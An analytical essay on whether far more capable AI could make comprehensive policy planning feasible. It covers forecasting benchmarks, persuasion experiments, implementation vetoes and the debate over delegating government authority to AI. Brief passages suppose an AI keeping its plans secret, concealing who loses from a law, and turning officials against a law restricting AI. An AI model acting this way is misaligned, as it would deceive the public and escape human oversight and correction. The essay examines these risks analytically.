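Lindblom thought in 1979 that even the best computers could not complete the analysis that comprehensive planning requires. In 2010, Ronald Scott argued that officials should no longer accept the low expectations of Lindblom's original 1959 article, because the tools had improved. He thought officials in 1959 had lacked the intellectual and computing capacity for the root method, but that more rigorous analysis had since become both possible and desirable.

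Scott conceded a good deal to Lindblom by treating politics as a complex adaptive system, whose parts keep adjusting to one another. In such a system, a government with an excellent analysis might still have to carry out its policy in steps. As an example of muddling through, Scott chose the American stimulus law of 2009, which he thought Congress had passed without properly analysing the crisis or the risks. The example is odd because Lindblom recommended limited analysis for small steps, and this law committed nearly $800 billion at once.

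### Which obstacles would yield

Lindblom and Scott could both be right, because planners face several obstacles and a far more capable analyst would not remove them equally.

| Obstacle | Example | What a far more capable planner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Comparing a million versions of a pension reform | Most of it, if the problem has a structure that the planner can find |
| Memory | Keeping every existing rule and past trial in view | Nearly all of it, for anything in writing |
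| Time for analysis | Finishing a study before parliament votes | Cut months to hours |
| Facts nobody has observed | How employers will respond to an untried rule | Infer some, design better trials, wait for the rest |
| People who react to the plan | Workers who retire early to escape a reform | Predict the common reactions, but people may react again to whatever it does about them |

Conflict over values is not in the table because it isn't a shortage of analysis.

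Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a comparable list in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, and asked what would still slow them down. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to output, and he wanted to ask the same about extra intelligence. It may add little when something else is short, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. He named five things that could limit the benefit of extra intelligence: the speed of the outside world, the supply of data, the predictability of the system, human and legal constraints, and the laws of physics.

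His list omits calculation, memory and time to think, so he evidently expects AI to overcome those limits. His point about data matches the fourth row of the table. He observes that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose among them, and that cleverer physicists might be stuck too. The table leaves out another limit he lists, the speed of the outside world. If a pension reform needs three successive trials and each takes five years to show results, the planner needs 15 years, even if it thinks for only a second between trials.

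Amodei expects these limits to loosen over time, as intelligent systems build better instruments and find ways around obstacles. His best evidence comes from biology. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the part of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, but they took another 25 years to realise what they could do with it. Public policy also has cases where the facts were available and nobody had connected them, and the northern cod may be one. But a finance minister can't experiment on an economy the way a biologist can grow a thousand dishes of cells and treat half of them. Biologists also mostly agree on what counts as a cure, while people often disagree about what a policy should achieve.

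### Planning when the planner can't see everything

Superhuman analysis would not fully solve even the computational part of planning. Theoretical computer scientists have used a model called a Markov decision process to work out how hard it is to plan under uncertainty. The model lists the possible states of the world. At each step the planner sees the current state and chooses an action, which determines the reward and the probability of each possible next state.

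The planner can find the best plan by working backwards. It finds the best action for every state at the final step, then uses those values to find the best action for every state at the step before, and so on back to the first step. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, this takes about 200 million multiplications, which a laptop can do easily.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the problem becomes far harder when the planner can't see the state. A finance minister, for example, sees last quarter's figures and has to guess the state of the economy from them. The best action may then depend on every signal received so far, so a complete plan needs an action for each possible history of signals. With two actions and two possible signals, a five-step plan has to cover 31 histories, so there are 2³¹ possible plans, or about 2.1 billion.

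They showed that finding the best plan is, in general, PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that the time needed to solve the hardest of these problems grows exponentially with their size.

Daniel Bernstein and colleagues extended the analysis in 2002 to several agents who share a goal but each see only part of the situation. In the small example, two agents have 2³¹ plans each, which makes 2⁶² pairs of plans, or about 4.6 billion billion. Each agent also has to allow for what the other may have seen. The general problem is NEXP-complete even for two agents, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Because the agents share a goal, all of the difficulty comes from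 the scattered information.

Governments have this difficulty because their ministries and field offices see different things and report late. An AI made up of many copies might largely avoid it. If the copies could share everything they saw instantly and without overhead, they would act as a single planner with incomplete information, which is the easier problem studied in 1987. That would give the AI a considerable advantage over a ministry, even if no single copy were very clever.

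These are worst-case results, and a planner doesn't have to solve the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also intractable in general, but in 2006 a team found a tour of 85,900 points in a problem from chip-making and proved it was the shortest. Practical problems often have structure that a program can use. A planner can also settle for a good plan instead of the best one. In 2010 David Silver and Joel Veness built a program that plans by sampling possible futures at random. It played a version of Pac-Man that has about 10⁵⁶ states and in which the player can't see the whole maze. Such approximations aren't guaranteed to be good in general, since approximation can be intractable too, but a strategist competing with people only needs a better plan than theirs.

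Complexity theory is therefore weaker support for Lindblom than it first appears. The more serious problem for comprehensive planning is that all these results assume the planner knows the probabilities. The Pac-Man program could sample possible futures because it had the rules of the game, but nobody has the rules of an economy, so a planner has to estimate what will probably follow each action. Forecasting is the closest skill to this that researchers have measured carefully.

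### AI forecasters catch up with the best people

Every two weeks, ForecastBench tests AI forecasting with 500 questions about future events. Half of them, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over the next few months, come from regular data series. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

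The test uses a version of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that in October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model 0.101. It extended the trend to project that the models would draw level in November 2026. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reported that the gap had narrowed to 0.017 by January 2026.

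In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, but the institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Progress was still faster than most people had predicted. In a survey published that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

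Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the superforecasters in that survey also explained why an early AI win might mean little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but several of the objections are sound. The human forecasts date from a single round in July 2024. The newest systems answer none of the questions from that round, so comparing them with the humans requires a statistical adjustment. Many questions are about weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data helps a lot. And so many systems enter every two weeks that one will eventually win by luck.

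Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments had shown that they do better in teams. It also cited a *Financial Times* test on the US central bank's interest rate decisions. The AI system did about as well as the market but, according to its own explanations, had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment was proud that its forecasters had been 100 per cent sure of a rate cut in September 2025, when the market was in the low 90s. But when a cut happens, a forecast of 100 per cent beats one of 92 per cent by only 0.0064 on the Brier score, so a single meeting is almost no evidence of better forecasting.

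The reliance on markets is a bigger issue. On market questions, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In 2025 one leading model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, compared entrants with the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of 527 entrants, 442 did reliably worse than that price, and none did reliably better once the analysis allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. This was a hard standard, because the price on the due date reflected ten more days of news than the price entrants were shown. But about three quarters of the systems on the leaderboard would have done at least as well by copying the older price.

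The institute runs its own basic models with and without the market price. On an index where always answering 50 per cent earns 50 points, Dominus found that the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. These models had no search tools, so the best systems surely depend less on the price. A planner considering a policy that nobody has proposed would have no market price to consult.

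Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professionals and AI bots answer the same questions during the same season. To calculate the score, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A negative score means the professionals did better. The scores come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the last column converts them into percentages.

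| Season | Bot team's score | Roughly how much less probability the bots gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11 per cent |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9 per cent |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16 per cent |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 18 per cent |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1 per cent |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3 per cent |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the ten best.

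People took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, and a bot came third. In August, with the summer tournament still under way, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with one of the companies competing, but had argued a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

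AI forecasters are thus about as good as the best human ones on questions that resolve within months. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, which only a clear AI lead would refute. The institute planned to replace the old baseline with new superforecasts collected in autumn 2026, but had apparently published no results from that round by early December.

### An accurate forecast can be bad advice

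Planning requires another kind of prediction, about what would happen under each option. A forecast that the central bank will cut interest rates by June can be checked in June. To decide whether to cut, the bank needs to know what would happen to jobs if it did and if it didn't, and it will see only one of those outcomes.

A perfect forecaster of events could mislead the bank. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong, and the bank cuts rates in 80 per cent of weak periods and 20 per cent of strong ones. A cut reduces the risk of recession from 50 to 40 per cent in a weak economy and from 10 to 5 per cent in a strong one. Recessions will follow 33 per cent of cuts and 18 per cent of decisions to leave rates alone. A governor who took these correct figures as advice would stop cutting rates, even though a cut lowers the risk in both weak and strong economies.

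Conditional prediction markets, in which bets count only if some condition is met, have the same flaw. Astral Codex Ten notes that nobody can word one so that it captures the causal claim its author had in mind. A user can ask an AI forecaster for the causal answer directly, but nobody can grade that answer afterwards. This is a handicap because developers rely on grading to find out which of their systems work well. They can check thousands of forecasts of events against what happened, but they have no such record for policies that nobody adopted.

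Long-range forecasts are also hard to grade. In connection with a new project against respiratory infections, Astral Codex Ten asked an AI forecaster for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system drew on hundreds of sources and gave 7 per cent. A rival system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave between 5 and 10 per cent. The agreement is encouraging, but all three may share a mistake, and nobody can check the forecasts against the outcome until 2040.

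The first of those forecasts took five minutes and cost $8, a price that could change how governments use forecasting. De Neufville argues that people can seldom decide what to do from the probability of one outcome. They also need to know why it is likely, what would change it and how the alternatives compare, and asking human forecasters all of that costs too much. At $8 each, a ministry could buy a forecast for every one of the 1,048,576 versions of the pension reform for about $8.4 million. But a ministry that planned comprehensively in this way would be choosing the most attractive of a million estimates. It would face the optimizer's curse in its worse form, where all the estimates share the same faulty assumptions.

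### Tests on lives and experiments

Matthew Salganik and colleagues organised the Fragile Families Challenge to test how well anyone can predict people's lives from a great deal of data, and published the results in 2020. They gave 160 teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 items of information about each, covering the years from a child's birth to age 9. The teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

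A prediction that explains none of the variation between families scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Complicated methods did only slightly better than a simple model with four pieces of information. The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the truth, which suggests that the data lacked something important that more calculation wouldn't have supplied. None of the teams had a modern language model. One might do better with the same files, but the files still wouldn't cover later events, such as a divorce or the arrival of a helpful teacher.

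The challenge tested predictions of what would happen to families when researchers did not intervene. Randomised experiments let researchers test predictions about interventions, because they compare similar groups of people who do and don't receive the treatment. Early results with language models were impressive. Luke Hewitt and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, and at 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which the model could not have read about. Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou (2025) reran 156 experiments from psychology and management with language models in place of people. The models reproduced roughly three quarters of the main effects but tended to exaggerate them, and they usually found an effect even where the original study had found none.

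Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, got a similar result with foreign-policy decisions. They compared human participants with simulated ones in three experiments where people decided alone or in groups. The simulations predicted the direction of the effects correctly in all three, but could get their size wrong.

The size of a policy's effect often matters to a planner as much as its direction. If a £2 reminder letter raises vaccination by five percentage points, each extra vaccination costs £40. If it raises vaccination by half a point, each one costs £400, and the money might do more good elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which treatments to test on people. That would make Lindblom's branch method more efficient by reducing wasted trials, but it would not replace the trials.

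Models have been worse at predicting what people do outside a survey. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) compared their predictions with the results of two trials, in Sweden and in rural Ghana, that had encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Some models misjudged the vaccination rate by as much as 75 percentage points, and the effects they predicted varied erratically in size and direction. Researchers then trained models on pilot data from the experiments. This helped only in Sweden, where the questionnaire had asked about attitudes to vaccination, and a standard statistical method did about as well with the same answers. The paper concludes that a model can reproduce outcomes without learning how an intervention changes them. It covers only two experiments, but they are the kind of evidence a health ministry would want.

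A simulated population can closely match a real one and still be wrong about a policy's effect. Suppose 60 per cent of people would get vaccinated without a letter and 62 per cent with one. A simulation that estimates 61 and 58 per cent is off by at most four points, which is good by the standards of opinion polling, but it wrongly implies that the letter discourages vaccination. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) gives this general warning in its title.

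Simulation is tempting for policy work because it seems to remove the problem of seeing only one outcome. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) used a GPT model to simulate people answering a survey about inflation. Each simulated person answered twice, once with information about economic conditions and once without it. If *g*(1; *x*) is the answer from a person with characteristics *x* who has the information, and *g*(0; *x*) is the answer without it, the effect on that person is

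τ = *g*(1; *x*) − *g*(0; *x*).

No survey of real people can measure this, because nobody can have a piece of information and not have it at the same time. Lindblom's official with the inflation problem would have welcomed such an estimate. But τ is the difference between two outputs of a model, and only a trial on real people can show whether they would react as the model predicts.

### Judging a proposal before anyone has tried it

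A comprehensive planner has to reject nearly all of its options without trying them. Researchers do something similar when they decide which project to pursue. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this skill in *TASTE* (2026) with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model matched the experts' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. A model that guessed would score 60 per cent or more on 92 pairs about one time in 30, so the best model may have had very little of the skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

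These are poor results for systems that can solve open problems in mathematics. A program can often check whether a proof is valid, while the value of a research proposal may take years to emerge. Still, *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, and a planner with better judgement than theirs would sometimes disagree with them. This defence of the models would be easier to believe if their choices had later turned out well. The test is also weak evidence of how well they would choose among pension reforms, where there is at least some record of what other countries tried.

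### When people read the forecast

Weather forecasts don't change the weather, but forecasts about people can change what people do. Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Her supporters grow complacent when they expect an easy win, so each point above 50 in the forecast costs her half a point. If a forecaster publishes the figure of 60, she gets 55 and the forecast is wrong. Writing *p* for the published figure, her actual share is

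60 − ½(*p* − 50),

and this equals *p* when *p* is about 56.7. A forecaster who publishes 56.7 will be right.

Herbert Simon proved in a 1954 article on election predictions that a self-consistent forecast of this kind always exists, as long as the vote doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. So people can react to a forecast and still be predictable in principle. But to find the figure of 56.7, the forecaster had to know how strongly supporters react, and that is the sort of fact nobody has observed before the first forecast comes out.

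More than one forecast can also be self-consistent. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and it fails. If the forecaster announces that the bank is sound, they leave their money in and it survives. Either forecast would come true, so greater accuracy wouldn't help the forecaster choose between them. A widely trusted AI making such a forecast would therefore decide whether the bank survived, even if no one had given it that authority.

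Policies change behaviour in the same way. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the practice of predicting a new policy's effects from patterns that had formed under the old one. Higher inflation had gone together with lower unemployment in many countries, and governments thought they could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Once workers and firms came to expect the inflation, they allowed for it in wages and prices, and in the 1970s both inflation and unemployment rose. This is a problem for the branch method as well as for comprehensive planning, because an official who had learned carefully from each small step would have learned a pattern that later steps destroyed.

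Sometimes announcing a policy is enough to change people's behavior. In March 1988 the British government said that from August, unmarried people buying a home together could no longer each claim tax relief on the mortgage. The housing market was already booming, and buyers rushed to complete their purchases before the deadline. A better analyst would probably have predicted the rush and advised the chancellor to make the change take effect at once.

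Opponents are harder to predict than home buyers, because they may be trying to be unpredictable. If a footballer taking a penalty chooses a side at random, even a superhuman goalkeeper can only guess until the player begins to move. Rivals with capable AI advisers of their own could work out much of a planner's strategy and prepare for it.

A strategic AI could try to avoid these reactions by keeping its plan secret. People would still respond to the effects once they felt them, and the AI would miss criticism that might have exposed its mistakes. It also could not take any step that needs open approval. A pension reform, for example, has to go before parliament, where the people who stand to lose from it can read the bill.

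## Consent, vetoes and delegated authority

Suppose a planner knew exactly how every worker and employer would react to a pension reform, and had found the best of its million possible versions. Parliament could still vote the bill down, a court could strike it out, and the office that pays pensions could take three years to change its computers. None of these institutions would need an analysis as good as the planner's to block or delay the reform.

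### Seventy agreements in Oakland

*Implementation* (1973), by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, is the best-known study of how many people a plan can depend on. It examines a 1966 promise by the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, of about $23 million for public works in Oakland, California. The projects were supposed to create some 3,000 jobs, mainly for unemployed members of minorities. The agency would pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease space, expand and hire. O'Toole (2011) recounts in *The EDA in Oakland* that the money was available, local leaders seemed willing and there was little conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened.

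Pressman and Wildavsky traced the programme through 30 decision points. Many of these required the consent of several participants, which made 70 agreements in all. If each agreement has a probability *p* and is independent of the others, the chance of getting all 70 is *p*⁷⁰.

| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 | Agreements that bring the overall chance below half |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 49 per cent | 69 |
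| 95 per cent | 2.8 per cent | 14 |
| 90 per cent | 0.06 per cent | 7 |

Agreements also take time. If each of the 70 took three weeks and they were reached one after another, the programme would need four years even if nobody refused. An AI could prepare every application overnight, but it would still have to wait for the port commissioners to meet.

Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that probability theory, used fully, gives planners much more hope than this. Agreements are often linked, so one makes the next more likely. A planner can also bundle several into one package, ask again after a refusal, or shrink the policy so it needs fewer agreements. If a policy starts out needing 70 agreements, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, three of these tactics could have the following effects.

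| Tactic | Chance that the whole programme goes through |
|---|---|
| Ask each participant once, separately | 2.8 per cent |
| Win ten agreements, after which the other 60 rise to 99.9 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Bundle the 70 into ten packages at 95 per cent each | 60 per cent |
| Ask once more after each refusal, with the same chance | 84 per cent |

These tactics would suit a superhuman planner, which could work out whom to approach first and keep asking indefinitely. But the last row holds only if refusals are random. Someone who refused because they would lose their job under the plan will probably refuse again, and if one of the 70 is certain to refuse and cannot be bypassed, the chance is zero.

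Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, criticised the original calculation more severely. He found no empirical basis for the probabilities and thought the model fitted only one special case of how governments carry out policy. He also suggested that success may require organisations to depend on one another, whereas the model treats each extra participant as another chance to fail. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their explanation to the events afterwards. The 70 agreements are therefore a useful count from one programme, and the percentages only show how quickly small risks compound.

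Oakland is also a better example of friction than of opposition. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed causes "of a prosaic and everyday character," such as the need to maintain agreements after the participants had reached them. A tireless and well-organised AI could probably remove much of that friction. Pension reform would be harder, because many of the people who could block it would understand it and still object.

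### The power to refuse

Lindblom argued in 1979 that the timidity critics had attributed to incrementalism came from vetoes, including those that property rights give businesses. For example, a government can offer a car maker money to build a factory in a poor region, but the company can decline, and no official can overrule it. If Lindblom was right, better analysis would not make governments much bolder, because their timidity did not come from a lack of analysis.

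A planner that knows others can veto its proposals would consider their chance of adoption when choosing among them. Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, developed a theory of policy choice in which that chance depends on who gains, who loses and by how much. Suppose a sweeping pension reform would be worth £10 billion a year but has a 20 per cent chance of passing, while a modest one would be worth £6 billion a year and has a 70 per cent chance. The expected value is £2 billion a year for the sweeping reform and £4.2 billion for the modest one. A planner with perfect knowledge of both reforms would propose the modest one, so vetoes can produce incremental politics even when there is enough analysis.

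The planner could also try to make a measure more likely to be accepted. Zeckhauser examined ten pieces of environmental legislation to see how their designers spread the benefits and costs. The designers could couple a measure with other legislation, phase it in, or manipulate uncertainty. The first two are ordinary politics, but manipulating uncertainty is less comfortable. People may not fight a law if they can't tell whether they will lose from it, so a planner that knew exactly who would lose might prefer not to say.

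Vetoes mostly hinder an AI that is trying to change something. If it were trying to prevent a change, such as a law restricting AI systems, it would need only one refusal. An AI with a 5 per cent chance of turning each of 70 independent participants against such a law would have a 97 per cent chance of turning at least one. If it worked through companies, their property rights would help it too. So the institutions that protect people from an ambitious planner could also protect an AI that people had come to regret.

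### A single aim in a divided society

Lindblom's argument from conflicting values applies only partly to an AI. He held in 1961 that a single mind avoids many of the difficulties a group faces, including some about values. An AI with a single stable aim is much closer to one person than to Congress, and this argument does not rule out such an AI ranking every option and looking for the best.

The conflict returns when the AI needs other people's votes. Suppose three legislators are considering three pension plans.

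| Legislator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
| Ben | Plan B | Plan C | Plan A |
| Carla | Plan C | Plan A | Plan B |

Suppose three people vote on three plans, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. As a group they have no best plan, however well they understand the consequences. An AI that wants Plan C does have a best plan, and if it controls the agenda, it can make C win by putting A against B first and then the winner, A, against C.

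However, Anna can prevent this by looking one vote ahead. If she votes for B in the first round, B beats A and then beats C, and she gets her second choice instead of her third. She can do this without being as clever as the AI, as long as she understands what she wants. With hundreds of legislators and dozens of clauses, the AI's advantage would be much larger, although the legislators could then ask their own AI advisers for help.

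An AI can't expect to end such conflicts by finding the right aims for everybody. Lindblom observed that people don't generally want society to agree on all its objectives, because they value diversity and change. An AI could instead look for measures that people accept for different reasons, as members of Congress did with old age insurance, but it would have to alter the plan to win their cooperation, or else change what they want.

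### How far AI changes minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on AI persuasion, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, opinions moved by an average of 8.3 points when models were told to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when they were told to concentrate on facts and evidence. In a follow-up on one model, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

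Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. The fitted trend gives about 1.6 extra points for each tenfold increase in training compute, so a thousandfold increase would add about five points if the trend continued that far. Telling a model about the person it was addressing added less than one point. Special training and prompting helped more, but where they made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate. A more intelligent planner would probably be somewhat more persuasive, but the experiments don't suggest that it could persuade everyone to accept whatever it proposed.

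AI is nevertheless more persuasive than elite debaters in this kind of conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, tested 56 such debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Eight hours of coaching with the same AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the researchers slowed the AI to human speed, with messages of about 50 words and a delay of a minute and a half, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

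The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed, and participants mostly could not tell which were accurate. That would help an AI writing to millions of voters, but it might help much less in a committee hearing, where everyone has to speak at the same pace and the other side can have claims checked before the vote.

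The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though even less remained of the human persuaders' effect. If a plan needs its supporters to stay convinced for four years, as Oakland's did, somebody would have to keep persuading them. Fading matters less when one conversation is enough to get a contract signed.

### From opinions to actions

Changing an opinion may not change what a person does. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Talking to the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.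 Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

The experiments with expert persuaders had a similar result for donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

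Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and these experiments barely test it. Participants could give away at most a bonus of a few pounds, and signing took a few minutes and perhaps led to some unwanted emails. A regulator who waives an inspection, or a shareholder who votes away control of a company, gives up much more and usually knows it. The results do suggest that an AI could mobilise people who already agree with it, which is often how a politician gets round an opponent.

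All the participants had also agreed to talk with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade its regular users without telling them. They built their own assistant, recruited 3,160 American voters and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

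The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a ballot on the subject, the hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the conversation by 21 points. One reason the hidden campaign had so little effect was that people seldom gave the chatbot a chance to raise the subject. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant, 40 per cent of the people in the hidden campaign never saw basic income mentioned.

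Lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole difference. If the campaign had no effect on people who never saw a mention, its average effect on the other 60 per cent was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company seeking real influence would have to persuade people openly, where regulators and customers could see it. This is reassuring about chatbots in ordinary use, but less so about a planner that needs to convince a few dozen officials, because officials who consult an AI about a bill have already raised the subject themselves.

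Small gains would also multiply across a chain of agreements. If better persuasion raised the chance of each agreement in the Oakland model from 95 to 99 per cent, the chance of all 70 would rise from under 3 per cent to about half. The experiments don't show that persuasion would achieve even that four-point rise with officials who have lawyers and colleagues to advise them and careers to protect. But an AI could become much better than people at getting plans through without being able to overcome every determined opponent.

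### Giving an AI the decision

An AI has less need to persuade people who have already handed it the decision. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement and promised that it would make government tenders free of corruption. Opponents called the appointment unconstitutional. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so legal authority stayed with a person. The United Arab Emirates chose a more modest title, announcing in June 2025 that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet in January 2026.

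A title is weak evidence of who decides. If Diella scored the bids and officials always approved the highest-scoring one, Diella would be deciding who received public money, even with no legal power. If officials changed its scores whenever they disliked the winner, it would be a minister in name only. Rama's promise depends on officials not interfering, but someone still has to choose the system's criteria and correct its errors, and corruption could move to those tasks.

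Governments have also delegated decisions to much simpler software. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's yearly income over fortnights, compared the result with their welfare payments, and sent out demands for repayment. Many people had earned their income in only part of the year and owed nothing, but they had to prove it. After a court challenge in 2019 the government gave up the method, and in 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million. The courts still had the power to stop the scheme, but using it took years and required someone willing to sue.

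In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies began to argue in public about how far such delegation should go. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and thought that in many cases it should. As Mills describes the argument, refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. Its supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once the statistics show they are safer.

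Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, the company's chief executive, who had said in February that people would want to turn life-critical and safety-critical cases over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their adversaries deployed them first. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on long-term policy, called the expectation of a handover extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety, but added that not all of them think it would be good.

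Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing over governance "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

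Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes. A car does not govern its passengers, while an AI that wrote laws on its own authority would be governing. But most of a ministry's work falls between these extremes. Scoring bids, ranking patients for surgery and choosing which companies to inspect are all tasks, yet an AI that did all of them would be making a large part of government policy. A more practical test might be whether the people affected can appeal and whether someone could still take the work back from the AI.

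### Whether the vetoes will last

The people who hold vetoes have good reasons to keep them. A legislator who can block a bill gets attention, concessions and campaign money for that power, and would lose all three by deferring to a machine. Using a veto takes no special ability, so an AI can't make it worthless by being cleverer. Resisting AI can also win votes. Mills reports that Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, invoked the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents." Even in Albania, where the prime minister wanted to show off his AI minister, a person remained legally responsible.

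The argument against human vetoes starts from competition. Suppose a bank's loan officer overrules an AI 100 times in a year and is right ten times. Each mistaken override costs the bank £1,000 and each correct one saves it £5,000, so her veto costs £90,000 and saves £50,000, before her salary. A rival that abolished the job would have lower costs. Her veto might still be worth keeping if it prevented a £10 million loss once in ten years, but the bank would see a net loss from it in the other nine.

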